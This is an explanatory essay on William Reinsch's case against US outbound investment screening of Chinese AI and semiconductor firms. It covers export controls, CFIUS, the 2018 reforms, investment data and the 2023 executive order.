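# William Reinsch on US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors

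## Reinsch's background and the 2018 choice to control technology, not money

William Alan Reinsch is an American trade policy specialist who oversaw US export licensing in the Clinton administration and now writes at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Since 2021 he has argued against outbound investment screening, meaning government rules that prohibit certain investments abroad or require investors to report them. The US Treasury has applied such rules to Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and artificial intelligence since January 2025, and Congress widened them by statute in December 2025. They add to an older system of export controls, which requires companies to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country, firm or use. Reinsch thinks the older system covers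 the real danger. Whether he is right depends largely on what American investors can give Chinese companies that doesn't already need a licence.

Reinsch spent 20 years on Capitol Hill, most of them as senior legislative assistant to Senator John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and then to Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, a West Virginia Democrat, according to his CSIS biography, *William Alan Reinsch*. As under secretary of commerce for export administration under President Clinton, he was in charge of licensing exports that have both civilian and military uses. He was then president of the National Foreign Trade Council, a business association that represents multinational companies on trade and tax policy, for 15 years. Alongside that job, he served from 2001 to 2016 on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security side of economic relations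 with China. He has also advised the law firm Kelley, Drye & Warren, and was a fellow of the Stimson Center, another Washington research institute, before he took the Scholl Chair in International Business at CSIS, where he is now emeritus.

### How the two older tools work

The United States screened inbound investment long before Congress considered screening outbound investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of federal agencies, dates from a 1975 executive order, as the investment scholar Sarah Bauerle Danzman told senators at a 2022 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023). Under the law as it stood in 2017, the committee could review a deal that might give a foreign person control of a US business. *The CFIUS Reform Legislation*, a guide by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the procedure. Filing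 was voluntary, but clearance gave the parties a "safe harbor" against later action. If they did not file, the committee could open a review itself. If it found a security risk, it could impose conditions, or recommend that the President block the deal or, if the deal had already closed, order the buyer to sell.

Export licensing starts with the item being exported. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes which items the licensing office can regulate. With some exclusions, the regulations cover every item in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign-made items that contain US parts or derive from US technology. Whether a covered item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Senator Sherrod Brown said when opening the 2022 hearing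 that the controls can apply to a technology such as semiconductors, a use such as military intelligence, or a user such as a Chinese quantum computing company.

Export controls cover knowledge as well as hardware. Letting a foreign person inspect equipment in a way that reveals controlled technology is a "release" of that technology, and so is explaining it in conversation. The regulations treat a release inside the United States as an export to the person's home country. They do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research, or any information that does not meet their definition of "technology". Advice on how to raise capital or whom to hire would ordinarily fall in that last category.

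Export controls apply even without a sale between unrelated parties. In a 2008 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations*, the Commerce Department acknowledged that many US companies had to export goods, software and technology to their own foreign branches and subsidiaries for day-to-day operations, and needed licences to do so. The department proposed letting approved parent companies move many controlled items among their own entities without individual licences, provided they kept internal control plans and accepted audits. This relief would have been unnecessary if transfers to a company's own plants abroad were already exempt. In 2018 Congress wrote the principle into law. Under the export control provisions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, controls apply "without regard to the nature of the underlying transaction", including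 to inter-company arrangements and joint ventures.

An American chipmaker that builds a factory in China can send the money without a licence from the Commerce Department, but it may need one for the machines, design files and technical instruction that make the factory work. For some goods, the requirement also depends on where the recipient's parent company is headquartered. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that advanced computing items need a licence when they go to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, even if the subsidiary operates elsewhere (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

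### The 2017 column on CFIUS

In 2017, as several members of Congress prepared bills to change CFIUS, Reinsch wrote a column for the Stimson Center about the coming debate. He wrote that everyone knew it would be about China and that he expected demagoguery. He listed eight possible changes, including a broader definition of national security, a test of net economic benefit, a list of countries for special scrutiny, and a reciprocity rule that would bar investors from sectors where their own country barred Americans.

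Reinsch generally thought CFIUS had sufficient tools to deal with acquisitions that threatened security, so some of the proposed reforms were unnecessary. He was especially doubtful about reciprocity, because it would let other governments' choices determine what the United States protected. He preferred that Washington decide for itself what mattered to its security and then defend that.

Reinsch did think two of the problems were real. First, a series of deals in one sector could together transfer something important even if each was harmless alone, and CFIUS could miss the pattern because the law required it to work case by case. Second, many arrangements short of an outright purchase never reached the committee, including new facilities built from scratch, joint ventures and technology licensing agreements. Reinsch estimated that there were thousands of these a year, compared with 271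 CFIUS filings in the previous year. He called intellectual property the "crown jewels" of the economy and wrote that there was clearly a problem to address. But he doubted that mandatory filing was the answer, since it "would surely overload the system", and he did not propose an alternative.

The column is about investment coming into the United States. Reinsch did not discuss whether the government should review American companies' investments abroad, so the column is not evidence for or against his later position on that. It shows that he took the leakage of technology through joint ventures and licensing seriously, and that he was already worried about how requiring everyone to file would affect a review body.

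### The outbound clause in the 2017 bill

Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) on November 8, 2017, with Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and eight other senators. Most of the bill dealt with inbound investment, but one clause covered outbound deals. As printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017), the clause would have given CFIUS authority over any deal, including a joint venture, in which a US company that worked with critical technologies supplied a foreign person with intellectual property and "associated support". It excluded ordinary customer relationships. The bill also allowed CFIUS to exempt partners from certain countries, such as those with a mutual defence treaty, and contributions where other laws already dealt with the risk.

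The clause covered only deals in which a company contributed intellectual property and support. A venture capital fund that bought shares in a Beijing start-up and brought only cash and contacts would have had nothing to submit. In 2017 and 2018, Congress debated a second review of technology transfer, applied to the deals through which it happens, which was narrower than the screening of capital that came later.

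Cornyn made his case to the Senate Banking Committee on January 18, 2018, in a hearing published as *CFIUS Reform* (2019). He argued that China pressed American companies into joint ventures to get their intellectual property and reproduce their capabilities in China, and that it had identified which emerging technologies were "not yet subject to export controls". He wanted export controls to remain the first line of defence, with CFIUS as the second because export controls had inherent limitations. He answered the objection that CFIUS would be overwhelmed with cases by saying that the threat justified the expense and that he would work to secure the resources.

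IBM made the opposing case in *Statement of Christopher Padilla* (Padilla, 2018). Padilla, the company's vice president for government affairs, had run export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush. IBM supported much of the bill's expansion of inbound review, but Padilla objected that the outbound clause would turn CFIUS into a "supra-export control agency", with power over transactions involving technology that the government had already decided not to restrict. He warned that selling a server with technical support to a bank in Singapore could require a review, as could licensing a database program to a Swiss drug company. He expected the caseload to grow from about 250 a year to many thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. He also argued that foreign competitors with similar technology would take the business, because the restrictions would bind only American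 firms.

Part of the disagreement was about drafting. The bill's exemptions could have excluded the Singapore server and the Swiss database. Padilla replied that the bill left the key terms to regulators, and that Congress should settle the scope itself. The two men disagreed less about the underlying problem than it seemed. Padilla saw "some justification" for the worry about emerging technologies. He also told the senators that the government had neglected its technology lists, and that the Defense Department had stopped updating the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Congress had established to guide export controls. Since 2012, though, a little-used regulation had allowed the Commerce Department to impose immediate controls on a new technology. Padilla thought the government should add any dangerous technologies that were missing from the list.

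That remedy, unlike Cornyn's, relies on a list, so it works only for technologies that officials have already recognised and described. Under Cornyn's, a reviewer looking at a particular deal could stop a transfer that nobody had foreseen. Padilla criticised that discretion as a "we'll know it when we see it" test that companies could not plan around. The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo of Idaho, did not take a side in his opening statement but cautioned against chilling commercial activity that export control law had traditionally covered.

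### What Congress enacted

By May 2018, the Senate Banking Committee's draft of FIRRMA had replaced the outbound clause with a requirement for a stronger export control process for "emerging" and "foundational" technologies, according to Covington's *CFIUS Developments Senate Banking Committee Releases Draft Managers Amendment to FIRRMA* (2018). The law firm Cleary Gottlieb noted that US technology companies had strongly resisted the proposals that Congress dropped. Richard Ashooh, who was assistant secretary of commerce for export administration at the time, remembered a more analytical process. In his testimony to a House committee, *Statement of Richard Ashooh* (2023), he recalled that worries about joint ventures with Chinese companies had led to a robust debate over expanding CFIUS. Once the participants had narrowed the issue to technology transfer, they could tailor the export control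 law to it. Both accounts can be true, since the companies had an interest in the outcome and also an argument that export control officials found convincing.

Two laws resulted, both enacted on August 13, 2018 as part of the annual defence authorisation act. FIRRMA extended CFIUS review to more kinds of inbound transaction, including purchases of real estate near sensitive government sites and some investments that give a foreigner access to or influence over, but not control of, businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It made filing compulsory for certain deals with foreign government involvement but left it voluntary for most others, so the universal filing Reinsch had feared in 2017 did not happen.

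The second law, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), replaced most of the Export Administration Act of 1979 and, unlike earlier export control statutes, has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* points out. Its section 1758 took the place of the outbound clause. The section, in the U.S. Code, works in steps:

- An interagency process identifies emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that existing lists miss. It draws on intelligence and on what CFIUS learns from its own cases, and it has to consider whether foreigners are developing the same technology and whether a control would hurt development in the United States.
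- The Commerce Department then sets controls on the technologies identified. With limited exceptions, it must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is one of them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Enacts the Export Controls Act of 2018* (2018) explains.
- When the applicant for a licence is a joint venture, the department may demand the names of the foreign partners and of their significant foreign owners.
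- The State Department proposes each technology to the international export control regimes. If a regime has not listed it after three years, the responsible US agency may decide whether to keep the control on its own.

Section 1758 set no date by which the first technologies had to be on the list. According to Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, the section essentially codified an existing regulatory process and directed the administration to make it a priority. Three years later, Reinsch similarly remarked that the Commerce Department had the duty and authority to identify such technologies even before Section 1758.

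In his 2021 CSIS column *Controlling Investment*, Reinsch wrote that the outbound investment proposal came from a fear that technology would follow money, with an American company buying or building a plant in a problem country and then sending over critical technology to get it running. In 2018 Congress, with the Trump administration's agreement, decided to control the technology rather than the money. Reinsch's explanation was that technology was what mattered and that the government already had a process for controlling it. The 2018 record supports him on both points, though the clause Congress rejected was itself aimed at technology.

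Ashooh defended the settlement but saw that American investors could still finance a technology in China that a US company would have needed a licence to export there. He thought existing authorities could be adjusted to address this. The 2018 laws allowed a US company to build a plant in China, but it had to apply to the Commerce Department for a licence before sending controlled technology there. The laws did not require a licence for a US fund that sent only money.

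## The 2021 argument that investment screening duplicates export controls

The White House reopened the question on July 13, 2021, when Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a summit on emerging technology that the administration was looking at American investment abroad. He was worried about investment that "could circumvent the spirit of export controls" or otherwise strengthen competitors' technology in ways that harmed US security. Reinsch replied soon afterwards in his CSIS column. He called the piece "a shot across the bow" because there was no new proposal to criticise yet.

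Reinsch argued that screening would duplicate export controls and that it would do economic damage. The second argument could be true even if screening duplicated nothing.

The redundancy argument rests on the 2018 settlement. Controlled technology transferred along with an investment already needs a licence, so the government can block the dangerous transfer without reviewing the investment. Reinsch also wrote that Sullivan's description of investment as a threat to the "spirit" of export controls was "effectively an admission that it wouldn't bypass the actual controls".

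That is correct about the law, but it doesn't answer Sullivan. The United States restricts exports of advanced chipmaking tools to make it harder for China to produce advanced chips. An American investor who helps a Chinese company develop its own tools breaks no export rule but still works against the rule's purpose. In an interview with Schneider and Hauser (2023), in *Outbound Investment Controls*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described the worry that American capital could help China get capabilities that American exporters can't supply, and that US export controls would become ineffective if Chinese companies got good enough at making their own equipment.

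### What Reinsch expected screening to do

Reinsch presented his practical argument as the more important one. Officials would need data on individual deals to assess the impact of investment, and he thought this would lead "inevitably" to a power to block deals they disliked. Companies would then have to report deals in advance or risk having to undo them after closing. If they asked which deals to report, Reinsch expected the government to say anything that could threaten national security, which would be useless to them. If pressed, it would name some technologies or sectors and add a catch-all for anything else it might find troubling. Washington would then argue again about what national security means and whether it includes farming or energy.

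Reinsch predicted that nervous investors would report harmless deals to be safe and overload the reviewers, which had also been his worry about mandatory CFIUS filing in 2017. Others would hold back. He wrote that some officials might welcome this if it meant more investment at home, but he thought people were more likely to hold on to their money until the rules became clear, which would reduce investment everywhere and slow economic growth.

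The argument is weakest where it assumes that collecting data will lead to blocking deals. This is a guess about politics, since a government can require reports and stop there. *Outbound Investment Screening Would Be a Mistake* (2022), by Inu Manak, a trade specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a pilot programme of roughly this kind that the Treasury suggested in May 2022. It included a reporting requirement and left any further action to Congress.

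Reinsch's guess about vague definitions was better. Manak's main subject was a 2021 bill by Senators Bob Casey and John Cornyn, which the House passed in February 2022 as part of a larger package on competition with China. The bill would have created a committee to screen investments that affected "national critical capabilities", a term that included medical supplies and that the committee could recommend expanding. It covered any transaction that "could result in an unacceptable risk" to one of these capabilities, and Manak pointed out that investors might not know their deal was covered. This is very close to the catch-all clause that Reinsch had predicted. Congress eventually dropped the proposal, so nobody found out how investors would have reacted. The Treasury rule that took effect in 2025 is a better test of Reinsch's forecast.

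The two arguments are also less consistent than they seem. Reinsch conceded that a fall in investment "may decrease the risk of technology transfer". If licensing already dealt with that risk, a fall in investment would do little to decrease it. He may have meant only that fewer deals would give companies fewer chances to break the rules. But then some risk remains even with licensing, and how much depends on how well the Commerce Department enforces the rules.

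### A chip plant and a venture fund

Reinsch gave the example of an American chipmaker that builds a factory in China and then applies for licences for the controlled machines, the process instructions and the training of local staff. If the Commerce Department refuses, the company is left with an expensive empty building. An official reviewing the investment for technology transfer would repeat the licensing officer's questions, so Reinsch is right that a second review would add very little in this case.

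Suppose a Californian venture fund buys a tenth of an AI start-up in Beijing, and one of the fund's partners joins the board. She finds the founders a head of engineering, introduces them to customers, and recommends the company to the investors it will need next year. As long as she doesn't share any designs, code or technical instructions that the export rules control, none of this requires an export licence, so screening the investment would not duplicate export controls. Those controls still limit what the start-up can do with the money, because a seller would need a licence to send it restricted American chips, but they do not affect the board seat, the recruitment or the introductions.

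The critics' main reply to Reinsch is that investors also provide what is often called know-how, which here means managerial help, contacts, reputation and other benefits that come with their money and need no export licence. Bauerle Danzman (2022), in her testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Toward a Balanced Outbound Investment Screening Regime*, accepted that export controls could stop the flow of technology. But she argued that venture investors also advise founders, sit on boards and share their networks. Their investment gives a company a "seal of approval" because other investors know that it has passed a careful check. And since a fund profits when the company's value rises, it has good reason to bring in more investors at each round.

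She made a similar argument about multinational companies, which complicates the factory example. Research on foreign direct investment has found that local firms learn from the multinationals they supply, make better and more complex products, and are more likely to become exporters. An American chip plant could strengthen Chinese suppliers in this way even if the Commerce Department had licensed everything the plant received. Most of this research is about economic development in general, so it makes the effect plausible in Chinese semiconductors but doesn't show how large it would be.

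Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, also used a chip plant as her example in *Outbound Investment Controls in a U.S. Economic Security Strategy*, her testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Kilcrease 2024). She agreed that export controls could deal with the technical knowledge such a plant needs. But its operators also have to manage complicated supply chains, keep a skilled workforce and find a commercial strategy that works in a harsh market. Few companies can do all this, and American companies are especially good at it. Kilcrease thought export controls would never be suitable for regulating those skills.

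Both critics wanted any new tool to avoid duplicating export controls, and neither wanted to control money for its own sake. Kilcrease's target was "smart money", or investment that brings expertise. She said that China had ample capital and that limiting broad flows of money was unlikely to achieve much. Both critics therefore agree with Reinsch about licensing technology and largely agree with him about investment that brings only money.

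The dispute depends on Reinsch's premise that technology is what matters in an investment. If American know-how helps Chinese companies build sensitive technology, and they can't easily get it elsewhere, screening does something that export controls do not. If know-how makes little difference or is easy to replace, Reinsch is right in practice, despite a gap in the law. He did not discuss know-how in the 2021 column.

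Derek Scissors, a China economist at the American Enterprise Institute, objected to the gap between what Americans may export to China and what they may finance there, which Ashooh had also seen. His objection does not depend on know-how. In *Testimony*, Scissors (2024) called the treatment of outbound investment "nonsensical in combination with other policies". *Sand in the Silicon* (2022), a joint paper by Bauerle Danzman and Kilcrease for the Atlantic Council, had given an example. When the Commerce Department puts a Chinese company such as Huawei on its Entity List, American suppliers generally cannot send it goods, software or technology, but the listing does not restrict investment. The case for consistency is good, but if the company can raise the same sum from someone else, it will build the same things despite a ban on American investment, and the profit will go to other investors.

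The joint paper also shows that US law had never separated technology and money as neatly as Reinsch suggested. Export control law already prohibited Americans from supporting a foreign military intelligence service, including by financing it. The two authors thought the government could extend such rules to investment in technology under the US arms embargo on China. That gives some support to Manak, who wanted the government to consider amending its existing tools before creating a new one.

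### How much American money and help reached Chinese AI companies

The most detailed public evidence comes from *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies* (2023), a study by Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, to identify investment deals in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021 that included at least one US investor. They found 167 US investors in 401 of 2,299 deals, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion for 251 companies, which was 37 percent of the $110 billion that all Chinese AI companies raised. About 91 percent of the deals with US investors were at the venture capital stage. Chinese investors were dominant overall, and they alone made 92 percent of the deals that had no US investor.

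The $40.2 billion is the total raised from all investors in funding rounds that Americans joined. Weinstein and Luong could see the size of a round and who joined it, but not how much each investor paid. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the total includes the whole $100 million. People have often missed this. Nikkei Asia's *China AI startups draw early funding from U.S. investors* reported that American investors had "funneled" more than $40 billion into the companies. CNAS's *A Call for Overdue Action to Rein In Outbound Investment* (2023) describes nearly the same sum, $40.29 billion, as funding from 243 US investors in 760 deals between 2015 and 2023.

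A House select committee tried to get the missing amounts from the investors. In July 2023 it wrote to four venture firms, apparently chosen from CSET's list of the ten most active US investors, according to Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of U.S. Venture Capital Firms* (2023). It later added Sequoia Capital China. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) found that the five firms had invested at least $3 billion in Chinese companies working on critical technologies, including more than $1.9 billion in AI companies that it accused of supporting the Chinese military or human rights abuses. These are minimum figures for only five firms, but they count money the firms themselves invested.

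Other estimates are also modest. Bauerle Danzman told the Senate in 2022 that US venture capital had put about $60 billion into Chinese start-ups of all kinds since 2010, compared with about $1.28 trillion in the United States. In *Statement for the Record* (2024), she found that US participation in the sectors covered by President Biden's 2023 executive order was "quite small", nearly all of it venture capital and nearly all in semiconductors. The other sectors together received only about $700 million in 2020. She supports narrow screening but warned against building a costly system to deal with a tiny problem.

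Know-how is much harder to measure than money. A database may record that Intel's venture arm joined a funding round, but not whether anyone from Intel then advised the founders. Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms* reported that it is difficult to judge from financial transactions how common or valuable this help is. It is also not always clear how American the help would be. GL Ventures made 11 of its 12 AI deals in China, and BlueRun Ventures made 20 of its 24 there. Advice from a fund whose AI deals are mostly in China might not differ much from a Chinese fund's advice.

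In the CSET figures, rounds with an American investor raised about $100 million on average and the others about $37 million, assuming Crunchbase records the amounts equally well for both. The difference could arise because an American name attracted other investors or because American funds chose companies that were going to raise a lot of money anyway, and the averages are not enough to separate the two explanations.

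In her February 2024 *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Luong (2024) gave the example of Intel Capital's investment in Easy Tech, a Chinese AI chip company. She said the investment raised Easy Tech's profile and led a state-backed venture firm in Zhuhai to invest more. If she is right about the cause, an American investor helped direct Chinese state money. But this is a single case, and the Zhuhai firm might have found Easy Tech on its own.

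### Whether Chinese companies need American investors

Even people who take know-how seriously tend to think that American money is replaceable. Weinstein told Nikkei Asia that Chinese AI companies would find money with or without US investors, and that the benefit to them was being able to say that Intel had backed them. Zachary Arnold, also of CSET, had told the US-China commission in 2021 that American capital was not a limiting factor for Chinese technology companies, which supports Reinsch. But he added in *Testimony Before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that they depended more on other foreign inputs, such as expertise, which supports Reinsch's critics.

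Chorzempa doubted the value of the know-how too. In the 2023 interview he said the key question was how indispensable US venture capital was to Chinese companies in sensitive sectors. He regarded capital as largely interchangeable, and he had not seen a rigorous argument that American contacts and advice gave these companies a huge boost. A Chinese investor who had trained for years at an American venture firm might offer much the same. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, objected that the most sought-after Chinese companies kept accepting American investors, so those investors must be offering something. That is a fair point, but founders can value an investor without depending on one. Reinsch did not take part in the conversation, but his CSIS colleague Emily Benson did. She thought there probably was a gap in US legal authority and wanted more data about it.

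Manak's article is the closest parallel to Reinsch's column. She too thought that export controls might already be enough and that unclear rules would discourage investors. She cited an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that the Casey-Cornyn bill would cover about 43 percent of US investment in China, and she expected investors from other countries to gain an advantage. She was more cautious than Reinsch about redundancy, writing that it was "not clear" whether screening would catch anything that export controls could not. Like him, she did not discuss mentoring, contacts or reputation, so she did not answer the critics' main concern.

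Bauerle Danzman, who did not oppose screening, also thought that companies from other rich countries might make the investments that Americans could not, so she wanted Washington to work with its allies. Some of the possible replacement investors are from countries that are not close allies. By August 2024 foreign investment in Chinese generative AI was growing, with the Saudi oil company Aramco in the lead, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, or ITIF (2024).

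The sceptics have been right about capital. Most of the replacement money has come from inside China. Foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8 percent of Chinese venture investment in 2018 but only about 20 percent in 2023, according to Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (2026). In 2024 state-owned capital supplied 82 percent of new commitments to venture funds. Chinese AI developers still raised large rounds, including $700 million by Moonshot in January 2026 and a reported $717 million by its competitor StepFun, according to Fortune (2026). Wang thinks that US investment restrictions may slow Chinese AI a little but are unlikely to change the outcome, because a shortage of funding is not holding it back.

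It is harder to say whether China has replaced the know-how. Foreign funds had brought the practice of taking high risks and paying out money in stages. The newer investors are less patient. Wang found that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Local officials, who change posts every few years, also prefer projects that show quick results. Yet in February 2026 Chinese models processed more text than American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Most of the foreign money had gone well before then, so American investors do not seem to have been indispensable by that point. They may have mattered more in earlier years, when Chinese funds had less experience.

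## The Senate vote and the executive order of summer 2023

The bill that Manak criticised in 2022 was the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act, which Senators Casey and Cornyn had introduced in May 2021. Its "critical capabilities" went well beyond technology and included medical supplies, disaster recovery, military and intelligence goods, and critical infrastructure, a term that covers sixteen sectors from agriculture to nuclear power. A US business planning to "shift or relocate" such a capability to a foreign adversary or a non-market economy would have had to notify a new committee led by the US Trade Representative. The committee could recommend that the President block the deal, and leading members of a dozen congressional committees could demand a review.

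The Rhodium Group estimate that Manak cited comes from *An Outbound Investment Screening Regime for the United States?* by Hanemann, Witzke and colleagues (2022). They sorted 6,309 American direct investments in China between 2000 and 2019 by industry, and 43 percent were in industries relevant to the bill. By value the share was 45 percent, or $110 billion out of $243 billion. They called this a historical snapshot, not a forecast of how many deals the committee would review. It is probably best read as an upper limit, since they counted every deal in a listed industry, whether or not it moved anything out of the United States. Most of the deals were classed as critical infrastructure, and the largest groups were car parts, chemicals and industrial machinery. The researchers thought many of them were harmless.

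### From a broad bill to a reporting requirement

The proposal that reached the Senate floor in 2023 was much smaller. *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, a CSIS commentary that Reinsch wrote with two colleagues, reports that the Biden administration encouraged Casey and Cornyn to scale back their earlier versions. Within the administration, Sullivan and other security officials wanted strong controls, while the Treasury and Commerce departments argued that American firms would lose business in China to Asian and European competitors.

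On July 25, 2023, the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add the two senators' new measure, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, to its annual defence bill. The measure covered six technologies: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, hypersonics, satellite communications, and networked laser scanning systems with civilian and military uses. Investors would have had to notify the Treasury of deals in China, Russia, North Korea or Iran at least 14 days before they expected to complete them. The Treasury could define the six technologies in more detail but apparently could not add to them, and it had no power to stop a deal. The measure was broad in that it applied to passive investments, such as shares held in a portfolio, as well as to joint ventures and some joint research. The House version of the defence bill had no equivalent.

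### What Reinsch and his co-authors wrote

Reinsch wrote the commentary with Thibault Denamiel, a research associate at his Scholl Chair, and Eric Meyers, an intern there. They published it in the two weeks between the Senate vote and the executive order. They accepted that the measure was more limited than its predecessors and was designed to gather information, but they expected it to have "a chilling effect" because it would show investors that Washington was willing to influence their ventures abroad. They also wrote that the United States was "conflating national security and economic policy", and that the health of American businesses was becoming secondary to security.

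Reinsch had also predicted a chill on investment in his 2021 CSIS column, but there he blamed vague definitions. The Senate measure removed much of that vagueness by naming six sectors, yet he and his co-authors still expected investors to hold back, this time because of the political signal. On that view, even a well-drafted reporting rule would discourage investment.

This claim is hard to test because American investment in China had already fallen a long way. Rhodium Group's *Big Strides in a Small Yard* (2023) put US direct investment at an average of $14 billion a year from 2005 to 2018 and less than $10 billion a year since 2019. Venture capital dropped from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022. No general screening rule existed in those years, although investors knew by 2021 that one was possible.

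There is some evidence that the signal mattered. Export Compliance Daily's *Outbound Investment EO Seen as 'Victory for the Moderates'* (2023) quotes a US official who told reporters in August 2023 that some investors had "already started to act even in advance of this". The official offered this as a sign that the policy was working, but the remark does not show which deals investors were giving up. If the government was about to ban those deals, the policy was working as the official said. If investors were also giving up deals that would remain legal, this was the harm that Reinsch and his co-authors had in mind.

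The commentary also leaves out the redundancy argument, which was central to the column. The authors mentioned that the coming executive order was expected to inhibit investment that "comes with know-how and expertise", but did not discuss whether such help made a difference. Three people signed the piece, so the omission is not evidence that Reinsch had dropped the argument.

According to the commentary, other think tank scholars had warned that if the United States acted alone, China could find investors in other countries, American companies would lose the business, and cooperation with allies would suffer. Reinsch's 2021 argument, as the column set it out, did not include this objection. The objection is hard to reconcile with his forecast of "less investment everywhere", because total investment doesn't fall if a Japanese fund buys the stake that an American fund has given up.

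### The order and the Treasury's first notice

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on August 9, 2023, relying mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), refers to "countries of concern", but its annex names only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Biden told the Treasury to ban some investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI and to require investors to report others. The Treasury could also force investors to undo a prohibited deal, a risk Reinsch had foreseen in 2021.

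The administration had adopted as its official reasoning the argument about know-how made in reply to Reinsch. The order refers to the "intangible benefits" of American investment, and Computer Weekly's *Biden administration bans investment in Chinese high tech* (2023) quoted a US official who said that China had plenty of money and that "the thing they don't have is the know-how".

The Treasury set out its first ideas for the rules in an advance notice, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), and gave the public 45 days to comment. Rhodium Group's summary of the technologies under consideration appears here in shortened form.

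| Sector | Possible bans | Possible reporting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | Chip design software, chipmaking equipment, advanced chips, advanced packaging, and supercomputers using certain advanced chips | Other chip design, manufacture and packaging |
| Quantum technology | Quantum computers and their components, certain sensors, and secure communication networks | None |
| AI | Software designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | Software designed exclusively for certain other uses, including cybersecurity, control of robots and facial recognition |

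The Treasury planned to make investors decide for themselves whether a deal was prohibited, notifiable or neither, instead of reviewing deals case by case as CFIUS does. Investors would have to report notifiable deals within 30 days of completing them. The Treasury proposed to exempt publicly traded shares, index funds, some small passive stakes in investment funds, and transfers of money from an American parent to its Chinese subsidiary.

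This design weakens part of Reinsch's 2021 case, because no official would ask the licensing office's questions again before a deal closed. The rules could still overlap with export controls, and in semiconductors the overlap was deliberate, since the Treasury took several of its technical thresholds from the chip export controls of October 2022. An American company planning an advanced chip plant in China would face both a ban on the investment and a licence requirement for the machines.

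Rhodium Group nevertheless identified two things that investment rules could add. They could stop Americans from financing Chinese versions of chips that the United States would not export, the gap that Ashooh also saw. They could also cover a technology at an early stage, before anyone could write the precise technical standards that an export control needs. Cornyn had made a similar argument in 2018 about technologies missing from the control lists.

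For AI, the draft made little use of that second advantage. Suppose the Beijing start-up with a Californian investor on its board is developing a general-purpose language model. Its software is not designed exclusively for any of the listed uses, so the investment would be neither banned nor reportable. Kilcrease told Export Compliance Daily that the proposal probably left out "a lot of the most exciting – and potentially risky – advances", although she thought the administration had largely found a middle course. The Treasury was considering using "primarily" instead of "exclusively", which would have covered more companies but been harder for investors to apply.

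Reinsch discussed the order on August 14, 2023, on *The Trade Guys*, the CSIS podcast he hosts with the trade specialist Scott Miller. An episode two weeks earlier covered the Senate measure. The published episode descriptions give the topics but not his opinions, and no press quotation from him about the order has been found. The commentary he co-wrote came out before the order and assessed a different measure.

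### The Benson and Allen paper

Emily Benson, then a senior fellow of Reinsch's Scholl Chair, and Gregory Allen, then director of the AI centre at CSIS, wrote an assessment for CSIS without him, *A New National Security Instrument* (2023). They argued that the government could control exports and review inbound investment but had no way to ensure that American capital, "both funding and know-how", did not advance foreign military capabilities. They called this a "conspicuous missing piece".

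Benson and Allen thought the number of covered transactions would probably stay low, and they described the American effect on Chinese AI development as minimal. A power can be missing without its absence having done much harm so far, but then the case for the order depends on preventing future harm or on learning more about the deals. The evidence of past harm in their paper is thin. It cites a US company that, according to the CSET study, invested alongside a Chinese company then on the Entity List, and American investment in the AI company SenseTime, which the Commerce Department later added to the list. They also mentioned an estimate that Americans had invested more than $200 billion in Chinese firms with military ties, but said the lack of data made it nearly impossible to confirm.

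Their view of the economic risk was closer to that of the commentary Reinsch had co-written. They warned that the order could chill ordinary business investment in China and might eventually make foreigners less willing to invest in the United States. But they thought allies and companies could come to value the programme if the administration kept it lean and showed that it improved security. The July commentary included no such conditions.

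### Complaints that the order was too narrow

Many members of Congress had the opposite worry. Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, called the order a small step in the right direction with loopholes "wide enough to sail the PLA Navy fleet through". In The China Project's *Biden to bar new U.S. money going to some China tech firms*, he complained that the order ignored passive investment. His committee was investigating the fund manager BlackRock and the index provider MSCI, and had preliminarily found that several of their index funds together held shares in at least 49 Chinese companies on US government blacklists.

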